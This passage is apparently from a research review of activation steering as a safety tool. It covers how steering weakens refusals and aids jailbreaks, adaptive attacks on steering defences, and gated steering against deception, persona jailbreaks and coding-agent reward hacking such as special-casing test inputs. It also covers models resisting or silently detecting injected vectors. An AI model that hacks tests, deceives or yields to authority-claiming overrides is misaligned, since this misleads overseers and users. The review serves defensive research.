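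The second part concerns how the model represents the request. Suppose a model refuses when the dot product of its activation h with some harmfulness direction w exceeds a threshold. Adding αv changes that score by α(w · v) on every prompt. If w · v is negative, harmful requests just above the threshold drop below it, whatever the developer intended v to do. In a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 30, the compliance vector moved about 61 per cent of harmful prompts to the harmless side of the boundary, and the JSON vector moved 58 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that such maps distort distances. The steered models also answered far fewer than 58 per cent of direct harmful requests, so crossing the boundary on the map evidently isn't enough to produce a harmful answer.

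Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the second part in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and attacked the steered models with two simple, fixed jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

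The meaning of a trait was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected jailbreaks. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models harder to jailbreak, while steering towards self-awareness made them easier to jailbreak. The effect depended on the angle between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the cosine similarity of the two directions and the effect on attack success under one of the templates was between −0.92 and −0.95. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no such relationship. The protective vectors also had drawbacks. The one against LGBTQ rights made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

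The angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction is a good warning sign, but their overlap accounts for only part of the harm. When Li and colleagues subtracted from each vector its component along the refusal direction, the effect on attack success typically fell by only 15 to 25 per cent in the larger models. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

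Some of the harm may not depend on the steering direction. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that steering in a random direction can raise compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 1 and 13 per cent. The JSON vector's 11.5 to 20 per cent on direct requests is not far above that range. It is hard to tell how much of the JSON effect is specific to JSON, because the models and settings differ, and Xiong and colleagues compared their steered models with unsteered ones rather than randomly steered ones.

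### Steering against over-refusal

Perhaps a developer could avoid the problem by telling the steering method what to preserve. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this on over-refusal, a model's habit of rejecting innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They ask whether steering changes only what it is supposed to change, a property they call specificity, and they distinguish three kinds:

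- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- Control specificity: it keeps closely related behaviour that should stay the same, in this case refusing requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity: it keeps that related behaviour when the inputs change, for instance under jailbreaks.

They compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, every method used explicit information about what to preserve. Four learned from examples that included harmful requests paired with refusals, and the fifth removed from its vector any overlap with a separate direction for genuine refusal. They also chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with innocent requests from compliance with harmful ones. They tested robustness by prepending each of 25 jailbreak prompts to each of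 100 harmful requests.

The table gives each model's score without steering, followed by the range of changes in percentage points across the five methods.

| Model | Innocent but dangerous-sounding requests answered | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmful requests with jailbreaks handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84%, +4 to +10 | 97%, −10 to +1 | 55%, −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84%, +4 to +10 | 88%, −3 to +5 | 60%, −18 to −5 |
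| Llama 3.2 3B | 68%, +16 to +32 | 95%, −8 to +1 | 92%, −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63%, +9 to +18 | 92%, +4 | 60%, −16 to −10 |

General and control specificity mostly survived, although one method badly damaged Qwen's general specificity. Robust specificity fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. For the largest model, it fell by 19 to 30 points from a starting level of 55, which is the 35 to 55 per cent drop reported in the paper's text. In tests with direct requests, every method appeared to make Gemma slightly safer, even though every method made it easier to jailbreak.

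Goyal and Daumé explain this by noting that, in Qwen, harmful requests with a jailbreak in front had activations much closer to those of harmless requests. A vector that increases compliance with harmless-looking requests therefore also increases compliance with disguised harmful ones. Ball and colleagues likewise found that jailbreaks make requests look less harmful to the model.

A simpler explanation is also possible for the two Llama models. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of a prompt and of steering add up in log-odds. If steering lowers the log-odds of a safe reply by 1 on every prompt, a model that is safe 97 per cent of the time drops to 92 per cent, while one that is safe 55 per cent of the time drops to 31 per cent. These losses of 5 and 24 points are close to those in Llama 3.1. Steering would then weaken refusal by the same amount on every prompt, but the safety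 rate on direct requests would fall only slightly because the model starts far from complying with them. This explanation fails for Qwen and Gemma, which lost little or nothing on direct requests, so the disguise probably matters more in those models.

The pattern also appears outside refusal. The same researchers steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory when the two conflict. The steering worked, and the models still answered well from memory when they had no document, but they also became easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

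### Searches aimed at the defence

In all these experiments, the attacker at most reacted to the model's replies. A steering defence also has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat it. *JBShield* (2025) presents a steering defence that checks the model's activations for two concepts, toxic content and jailbreaking. If both are present, it adds a vector that strengthens the toxic concept, to help the model detect it, and subtracts a vector for the jailbreak concept. This is conditional steering, which edits activations only on some inputs.

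The original JBShield paper reported an attack success rate of zero in some settings on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, even against an attack adapted to the defence. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a stronger adaptive attack for the same model. Against the detection stage, it succeeded on an average of 46.2 per cent of requests across five configurations, with a maximum of 53.4 per cent. Against the full defence, including steering, its success rate reached 30.7 per cent. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples didn't stop the attack, so the researchers attribute the weakness to the design.

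Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, producing 15 numbers per prompt, and flags prompts with unusual combinations of these numbers. It needs no examples of jailbreaks. Given one of the new attacks and one legitimate prompt, it rates the attack as more suspicious 99 per cent of the time. When they attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, their best attempt succeeded on 7 per cent of requests and needed 13 times as much computing.

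That is a large improvement, plausibly because an attack has to suppress refusal while keeping the pattern across layers looking normal, and these aims conflict. But the people who attacked the replacement also built it, as was true of the original defence when its rate was zero. Derya and Sunar note that earlier attacks got past other detectors that flag unusual activations. The new detector also only detects attacks, so its results don't show that the steering half of the original defence can withstand an adaptive search.

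*CounterSteer* (2026) comes closer to showing that. It describes a steering defence that protects AI agents against prompt injections. In tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, the defence held against every adaptive attack that tried to make the agent use a tool for the attacker's purposes. It did worse against attacks that only alter a detail of an action, such as a value passed to a tool, where a search succeeded in 13 of 18 cases. The steering vector came from examples that claimed authority, and attacks with blander wording got past it. The size of this weakness depends on the scoring, though. Under a stricter, exact-match count, only 2 of 864 queries succeeded.

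In a further test, an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote each injection against the defended agent. The original injections succeeded 14.7 per cent of the time, and rewriting raised this to 17.5 per cent. That is a gain of 2.8 points, compared with about 7 against each of the two strongest rival defences. Few results for steering under a real search are this good. However, the attacks again came from the defence's own developers. Injections also pose a different problem from jailbreaks, because the text to resist comes from a third party and the user usually wants the agent to ignore it.

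### Repairs and re-testing

Some repairs to ordinary steering vectors look promising. Xiong and colleagues made a second compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. In Llama 3, it cut the success rate of direct harmful requests from 36 to 5 per cent and that of the CoP search from 93 to 76 per cent. The unsteered model's rates in the same comparison were 4 and 73 per cent. This was a preliminary test on one model, and the 93 per cent doesn't match the 81 per cent in the main results for what appears to be the same setting. The unsteered model also refused only two harmless requests in a hundred, so the repaired vector had almost no room to increase compliance with such requests.

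Goyal and Daumé gave most of their methods the same sort of mixed examples and still found a loss in every model. Their experiment is broader, so it should count for more. A 2026 workshop paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) uses optimisation to find a single direction to remove from a finished steering vector. According to its summary, this substantially reduced the damage to safety, including under types of attack not used in the optimisation, and kept most of the intended effect. That would be a clear advance on removing the ordinary refusal direction, as Li and colleagues did. Like any repair fitted to known attacks, it still needs testing against an attack search that takes the repair into account.

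Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector as a software patch and testing the steered model again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. Retesting would have caught every failure in their study. It works only if the tests include jailbreaks, because Goyal and Daumé's models would mostly have passed a test with only direct requests. Testing lets the developer reject a bad vector or knowingly accept the harm it does, but it doesn't remove that harm. The developer can save effort by first checking the angle between the vector and the refusal direction.

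It is unclear how far these results apply to the largest current models. The experiments used open models, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer and many from 2023 and 2024, and companies may train newer models so that refusal depends on more than the first few tokens of a response. Size alone is no reason to expect less harm from steering. Among the Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested, the effect of a given overlap with the refusal direction was about 50% larger at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The later conference version of *Steering Externalities* also reports harm from vectors that improve truthfulness and reasoning, in addition to those for compliance and formatting.

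A developer could also turn off a compliance vector for harmful requests, which would leave the model's refusals unchanged. Researchers have tried a related idea, activation capping, against jailbreaks that give the model a persona. But selective steering requires a way to detect harmful requests. If the detector uses the same activations that jailbreaks make look harmless, a disguised request could turn on the compliance vector, which would make the model more willing to answer it.

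## Steering that acts only past a threshold

A steering vector added at every token also changes the tokens that needed no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, give the example of a vector that makes a model write about pears. At a constant strength, it puts pears into answers that have nothing to do with fruit. They object that constant methods steer every input as if it needed correction. Steering inputs that don't need it can do harm, as when a vector for helpfulness or formatting weakens refusals.

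Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* that the harm can also build up over a long output. If each edit had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of derailing the text, a reply with 1,000 edited tokens would go wrong 63 per cent of the time, and a reply with 20 edited tokens 2 per cent of the time. Several groups have therefore added a gate, a test that each activation must pass before the software edits it.

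### Caps and floors

Let v be a direction of length one, and let p = v · h be the component of the activation h along it. Constant addition and the two simplest gated rules are:

- Addition: h' = h + sv, so the component becomes p + s.
- Cap: h' = h − max(0, p − τ)v, so the component becomes the smaller of p and τ.
- Floor: h' = h + max(0, τ − p)v, so the component becomes the larger of p and τ.

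Here τ is the threshold. A cap suits a direction that represents something unwanted, and a floor suits one that represents something wanted. Both are forms of activation capping.

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is h = (5, 5), the component of h along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. This exceeds a cap of 4 by 3, so the cap subtracts 3v = (1.8, 2.4), which leaves (3.2, 2.6), whose component is 4. Adding sv with s = −3 would give the same result. But an activation of (1, 2) has a component of 2.2, so the cap does not change it, while the addition lowers its component to −0.8.

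A cap also guarantees that no activation leaves the edited layer with a component along v above τ, whatever the input. Constant addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so an input that starts far enough along v can still reach the region where the model misbehaves. The cap's guarantee covers only the component along v at the edited layer. Later layers may raise that component again, and activations with a component below τ pass through unchanged, including any at which the model misbehaves for a reason unrelated to v.

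The gate need not be all or nothing. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train a small classifier at each layer to give a number g between 0 and 1, according to how closely an activation resembles those from undesirable text. They then mix the original and steered activations in that proportion. For an additive vector this comes to

h' = h + g(h) × αv

so a token rated 0.9 gets nine tenths of the edit and a token rated 0.1 gets one tenth. In their tests on toxic text, this gave a better balance between reducing toxicity and keeping the model useful than three earlier conditional methods, AlphaSteer among them.

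### Correcting only the dishonest tokens

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a gate to make models answer honestly when instructed to deceive. In each scenario, the system prompt tells the model that it made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The prompt ends by telling the model either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. A user then asks about the mistake.

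From 50 such scenarios the researchers collected honest and dishonest answers and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate their activations. The classifier supplies both the direction v and a boundary m along it. Tokens with a component above m count as honest, and the software leaves them alone. For tokens below m, the researchers tried two projection-aware rules:

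- Target rule: p' = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest answers' components.
- Mirror rule: p' = p + 2α(m − p), which at α = 1 reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

With a boundary at 4 and a target of 6, three tokens would fare as follows:

| Component before | Constant addition of 3 | Floor at 4 | Target rule | Mirror rule, α = 1 |
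|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The mirror rule barely moves a token that falls just short of the boundary, whereas the target rule moves it all the way to 6.

A language model graded the answers to 112 new scenarios for honesty, from 0 to 100. The steered scores below come from the best layer and strength in a sweep:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.6 27B |
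|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest, no steering | 93 | 94 |
| Told to deceive, no steering | 24 | 31 |
| Told to deceive, constant addition | 75 | 80 |
| Told to deceive, target rule | 77 | 66 |
| Told to deceive, mirror rule | 62 | 54 |

All three methods recovered much of the lost honesty, and constant addition did at least as well as the gated rules. The argument for gating therefore depends on its having smaller side effects. The unsteered Llama scored 82 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU. The mirror rule lowered that score by about 3 points, and constant addition lowered it by about 13. Constant addition also made the models repeat themselves more in long conversations.

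The target rule is also selective, but it lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues traced the drop to the classifier's boundary. Llama's activations for neutral text, such as exam questions, often fall on the dishonest side, so the rule changed tokens that needed no correction. The changes were also large, because the best setting put the target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest mean. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers, with no examples of text to which honesty is irrelevant. For this reason, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train their gate against a separate control set of neutral text.

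Much of the benefit came from steering the prompt tokens. When the researchers steered only the tokens the model generated, honesty in Llama reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the model begins its answer. If so, the main experiment shows less about a model that deceives without being told to.

The experiments also covered other sources of dishonesty. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the target rule raised Llama's honesty score from 54 to 81 per cent, and the mirror rule to 76 per cent. In a version of the game Among Us, where hidden impostors win by lying, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's share of wins from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with the target rule and 80 per cent with the mirror rule.

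The protection is narrow because the gate was built to recognise dishonesty, and a model can give bad advice without being dishonest. In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice until 41 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The honesty rules raised its MASK score above the original model's, but 24 per cent of its answers were still misaligned with the target rule, and 21 per cent with the mirror rule.

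### The Assistant Axis

A gate can also depend on something broader than one trait. Chat models learn to play a helpful assistant, but they can slip into other characters, some of which behave badly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has slipped from the assistant character.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They used a language model to judge which answers were fully in character, then averaged the activations over those. They also averaged the activations over the model's ordinary answers. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is the mean ordinary activation minus the mean of the role activations. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie towards its Assistant end,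 and ghosts, bards and hermits lie towards the other.

The intervention sets a minimum on the component along this axis, which makes it a floor in the terms used above, though Lu and colleagues call it a cap. To choose the threshold, they computed this component for 912,000 answers, some ordinary and some in character, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Editing a single layer did too little, so they tried blocks of neighbouring layers and chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

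The 25th percentile is also close to the average for the model's ordinary answers. If an ordinary answer averages about τ, many of its tokens must lie below τ. The floor therefore probably edits normal conversation quite often, though usually by a small amount.

The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character likely to go along with a harmful request. Without steering, these succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time in the three models studied, while the same questions asked without a persona drew harmful answers 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time. The floor cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised the scores slightly.

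This is a good result for a defence that needs no retraining, but the 60 per cent reduction is relative. Cutting success rates of 65 to 89 per cent by that much leaves roughly 26 to 35 per cent, still many times the rate for plain questions. Lu and colleagues also chose the threshold and layers using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they report results, which tends to make the figures look better. The jailbreaks came from an existing collection, so this was a static attack.

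The floor may be more valuable when nobody is attacking the model. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code but drifted away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the floor in place, the model recognised the distress and suggested that the user also turn to other people. Such cases are few and hand-picked, but this kind of drift is an average-case problem, so a floor that prevents most of it is very useful.

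### A threshold set in English

All of this work was in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages on Qwen 3 32B, with a smaller set of 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English one ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, and averaged 0.74. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.97, and two in Swahili had 0.89, so noise explains little of the difference between languages.

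They then measured where the model's ordinary answers in each language fall on the English axis relative to Lu and colleagues' threshold. Only English averaged above the threshold. The other 30 languages averaged below it, and those with less text on the web tended to average lower (a rank correlation of 0.83). A floor calibrated on English would therefore edit ordinary, harmless answers in every other language tested, and edit them most in languages such as Swahili, where the model is likely to be weakest already.

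Yoo and colleagues measured only the positions and did not apply the floor in other languages, so how much it would damage answers in those languages is unknown. The benchmarks on which Lu and colleagues found no loss are in English, so they don't measure this damage. Yoo and colleagues also relied on machine translation that no native speaker checked.

The direction transferred across languages better than the threshold did. Yoo and colleagues tested constant addition in nine languages, using a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral character. On average across the languages, steering towards the Assistant end cut the share of clearly harmful answers from 51 to 23 per cent. Each language's own axis did slightly better than the English one, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. When they steered away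 from the Assistant, the own-language axis raised harmful answers by 2.1 points more than the English axis did. Constant addition needs only a roughly correct direction, whereas a gated rule also depends on the normal range of activations along that direction, which in this model varies by language.

### Reward hacking in a coding agent

Meek and colleagues compared gated steering, constant steering and a plain written instruction on the same task. They studied reward hacking, which here means passing a program's tests without writing a correct program. Their model, Qwen3.5-27B, worked as an agent on coding problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the stated task. An honest agent submits a correct program, which fails the tests. An agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by detecting particular test inputs and returning the expected answers.

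The vectors came from a small set of 103 labelled runs, 42 of which ended in a hack. The researchers used 24 of the hacked runs to build the vectors and 8 to choose the layer and thresholds. A language model marked the sentences in which the agent moved towards cheating and those in which it declined to cheat. The difference-of-means direction points from declining towards hacking.

In the reasoning before a hack, the highest component along this direction within a stretch of tokens predicted hacks better than the average did, so hacks seem to follow brief spikes. This suggested using a cap, which cuts off spikes and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. For comparison, the researchers also trained an optimised vector, adjusting it until the model became less likely to write 108 of its own hacking sentences and more likely to write statements such as a promise to submit an honest attempt.

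The final test used 30 problems, each run twice. The model also attempted the original, solvable versions, as a check on its ability.

| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference of means, cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Difference of means, cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
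| Difference of means, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Difference of means, cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Difference of means, constant addition of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, constant addition of 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Steering clearly reduced hacking. Finer comparisons are unreliable because each row has only 60 runs of each kind. A rate of 2 per cent is one run, and a rate of zero could reflect a true rate of up to about 4 per cent. With the optimised vector, the solve rate rose from 75 to 82 per cent, which is four or five extra problems. At strengths of 12 and 20, the solve rate with the same vector was 77 and 72 per cent, so there is too little evidence to conclude that it improves coding.

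The table does not support the idea that a cap does less damage than constant addition. With the plain vector added at −6, the agent never hacked and solved as many problems as it did with the best cap. Sixty runs may be too few to show a difference, or constant edits may do little harm on short programming problems. With the cap at −8, 25 per cent of runs were neither hacks nor honest submissions, up from 13 per cent without steering, so the cap may have prevented some hacks without getting the agent to submit an honest answer instead.

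Floors were less effective. Meek and colleagues built a direction from the passages in which the model cited the written specification, then set a minimum for the model's activations along it. This reduced hacking only to between 10 and 22 per cent, whereas adding the same direction constantly reduced it to 3 per cent.

The written specification worked about as well as steering and needed no access to the model's activations. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are more fragile. They tested this by adding one sentence to the task that invoked the task owner's authority and waived any rule that prevented the model from passing the tests. The sentence undid most of the specification's benefit, even though the specification included an instruction to treat such instructions as void. But they didn't test the steered models with the same sentence, so the experiment shows that the prompt is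 fragile, but not whether steering is any sturdier. A single fixed sentence is also a mild attack compared with a search for effective ones.

All of these figures come from one model. The vectors also worked on another kind of task, a set of written questions on which the unsteered model gamed the grading criteria 42 per cent of the time. Constant addition of the difference of means lowered that to 28 per cent. An optimised vector retrained with more suitable sentences lowered it to 6 per cent, but 11 per cent of the model's answers were then degenerate, against 4 per cent without steering. The activations were distributed differently on these questions, so the researchers first had to set new thresholds and strengths on 91 examples. As with languages, the direction transferred but needed recalibrating, and a developer who updates the model may have to recalibrate a reward-hacking monitor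 too.

### When the gate misreads an input

A gate can fire when it shouldn't, as it did on Llama's exam questions and as an English threshold would in Swahili. The user then gets a worse answer, but the safeguard is still in place. The opposite error is more serious for safety. If the gate never fires during a reply, the user is talking to the unsteered model. Writing p(x) for the unsteered model's chance of failing on input x,

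R_worst of the gated model ≥ max p(x) over all x in S that never trigger the gate

Constant addition has no such bound, because it changes the model's activations on every input. An attacker therefore can't reuse an attack that worked on the unedited model and be sure that the steering won't interfere with it, though constant addition may fail on other inputs.

How bad this is depends on how often harmful behaviour leaves the monitored component looking normal. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence. They had Qwen play each of the 275 roles for one turn, then asked a harmful question. The position along the Assistant Axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Activations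 near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, which is encouraging for a floor, but nobody had selected the prompts to keep activations near that end while asking for something harmful.

Developers can shrink the unprotected set by tightening the threshold. In Meek and colleagues' study, lowering the cap from 0 to −12 reduced hacking from 10 per cent to zero. But a tighter threshold also edits more ordinary tokens, and a tight enough one loses the selectivity that justified the gate. Tightening also doesn't help against harmful behaviour that doesn't show up along v at all.

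An adaptive attack on a cap or floor would search for inputs that produce a harmful answer while keeping the component on the permitted side of the threshold. None of the tests of the Assistant floor, the honesty rules or the reward-hacking caps included such a search. The nearest evidence comes from JBShield, which also steers only when a detector fires. Derya and Sunar's adaptive attack often got past that detector.

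## Models that notice or recover from steering

A steered model can also undo some of the steering without an attacker. If a vector pushes a reply off course, the model can read the evidence in its own text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe how a model sometimes writes something like "wait, that's not right" partway through an answer, starts again and does better, even though the software is still adding the vector at every token. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

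### Restarts in mid-answer

McKenzie and colleagues asked five models with 2 to 70 billion parameters 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. As each model answered, they steered it towards an unrelated topic, using the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature as the steering vector. They left out features that the question would activate anyway and features with abstract labels. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each reply into attempts at each explicit statement that the model was starting over, then scored each attempt for relevance. The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the first attempt.

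In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began with an explanation based on standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, which scored 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

In the table below, a restart counts as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first, by any margin.

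| Condition | Replies with a restart | Replies with a successful restart |
|---|---|---|
| All models, no steering | 0% | 0% |
| Four smaller models, steered | 1.2% or less | under 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The same, with 26 chosen features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| The same, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

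There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered replies, so steering caused them. The source of the vector made little difference. With vectors made from the activations for random Wikipedia article titles, Llama 3.3 70B still restarted successfully in 3.6 per cent of 278 replies.

It is less clear why only the largest model did this at a substantial rate. The models differ in design and training as well as size. McKenzie and colleagues also steered the largest model 41 per cent of the way through its layers, compared with 48 to 62 per cent in the others, and they chose that layer partly because self-correction was easier to see there. Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers afterwards in which the model can correct for it.

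### Reading the text or sensing the vector

A steered model might restart its answer because the text so far plainly doesn't answer the question, which it could detect in anyone's text, or because something inside it registers that its activations are abnormal. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies from the steered model and had the same model continue them without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of its restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded.

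Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so restarts can be explained without an internal alarm. The difference in restart frequency may be exaggerated, because the researchers needed long off-topic passages and left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. The difference in success suggests that the vector keeps impairing the answer after the restart.

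It is less clear why the model stays on topic after it restarts. Once it has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences could keep it on topic without further resistance. The researchers tested this with 447 episodes, scoring only the text that followed. The continuation averaged 8.7 with steering and no helpful text before it, and 30.4 after a relevant passage of matching length taken from an unsteered reply. The text the model wrote after its own restarts averaged 54.5.

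McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent relevant text explains about half of the recovery. They suggest that the other half could come from the wording of the correction, internal mechanisms that resist the vector, or both. But part of the gap may simply be a selection effect. They count an episode as resistance only if the second attempt scored higher than the first, so the 54.5 comes from text already selected for success, while the continuations that averaged 30.4 were not selected this way.

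The best evidence that something inside the model contributes to this resistance comes from removing features. The researchers compared the model's activations on correctly paired questions and answers with those on shuffled pairs, and found 26 features that differed. Setting these to zero cut successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while removing random features of similar activity did not reduce them. With nearly 4,900 replies in each of the two main conditions, the drop is unlikely to be chance. Still, most of the resistance remained, and about half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, which would be unexpected if they detected off-topic text. A check on 20 new questions adds little evidence. Removing all 26 features lowered the success rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a difference of about three replies and a smaller reduction than the 30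 to 45 per cent given in the paper's text.

The large effect of the instruction also does not show that the model monitors itself. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic made restarts about four times as common, but the share that succeeded stayed at about half. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction similarly made it restart more often but no more successfully.

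The 3.8 per cent figure could understate or overstate how often a model would resist steering used as a safeguard. It leaves out silent recoveries, which McKenzie and colleagues tried to count with a second judge. They dropped that count because human readers disagreed with the judge's scores. The study also used only concrete topics, on the reasoning that models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. Vectors for honesty or refusal are abstract, so models may resist them less often. Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering worked well on the same Llama model, so any resistance did not cancel its effect.

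A user can tell a model to get back on track as easily as a researcher can. If each attempt succeeds 14.8 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts would produce at least one recovery 80 per cent of the time. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether models recover in this way from steering used for safety.

### The usable range of strengths

Every steering vector has a minimum strength, below which behaviour hardly changes, and a maximum, above which the text becomes incoherent. It is usable only if the minimum is lower than the maximum. Recovery raises the minimum, because the vector then has to be strong enough to keep the model from returning to its original behaviour. When McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths on Llama 3.3 70B, recovery was most common just below the strength they had calibrated. At higher strengths, the replies broke down into repetition. A developer can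 therefore stop a model from recovering by steering harder, but the replies become less coherent as well as less helpful, and the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of the strength.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the range of usable steering strengths narrows as models improve, and supports this with an informal test on the Gemma 3 models. The author had Claude make a steering vector by subtracting the activation at "hawk" from the activation at "owl" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. At each strength, the models answered a question about what type of bird a caracara is and five simple Python coding questions. A strength was usable if the model called the bird an owl and could still code. The range was narrower in larger models, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the steered answer. The three smaller models showed the same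 pattern on two more questions, one about geography and one about planets.

The author chose false facts to imitate steering against test awareness, which also aims to make a model believe something untrue. The imitation is loose, as the author partly concedes, because a well-known fact may be harder to override than a vague inference about whether a conversation is a test. The author also suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers, with more redundancy. If so, they could withstand the steering vector without noticing it.

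Commenters objected that the post tested the crudest form of steering on very few questions. One suggested that larger models have more complicated internal representations, so a push in a straight line takes their activations outside the normal range. He thought a better vector might restore the usable range. Another recommended editing more layers, and reported that his own method, which steers through the weights, showed no clear decline in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that the question needs a more rigorous study, but pointed out that relying on steering would then mean continually finding better methods.

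Three questions are too few to establish a trend, and the other evidence on model size is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which contrastive activation addition became less effective in larger Llama 2 models. Li and colleagues' results for Qwen models of different sizes suggest the opposite.

### Detecting an injected concept

In the experiments with restarts, a model could find the problem by reading its own text. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, removed that possibility. He told models that he might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they noticed any. He added a vector for a concept on some trials and nothing on others. He made one vector by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. When he added this vector, Claude Opus 4.1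 reported an injected thought and identified it as related to capitals. It did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so the detection must have happened within its activations. Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts only some of the time, and other models did so less often.

A model steered towards a word may say it without having noticed anything, so such answers need careful scoring. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore uses a grader to check whether the model claims to have noticed an unusual or injected thought. An answer that seems to report physically detecting the named object differs from one that reports a thought about it.

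A model may also detect a vector without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked about them afterwards. By default the model denied that anything had happened, reporting only 0.3 per cent of injections. But when the researchers converted its intermediate activations into word predictions, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. After the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 per cent of injections, while false positives rose by only 0.6 per cent.

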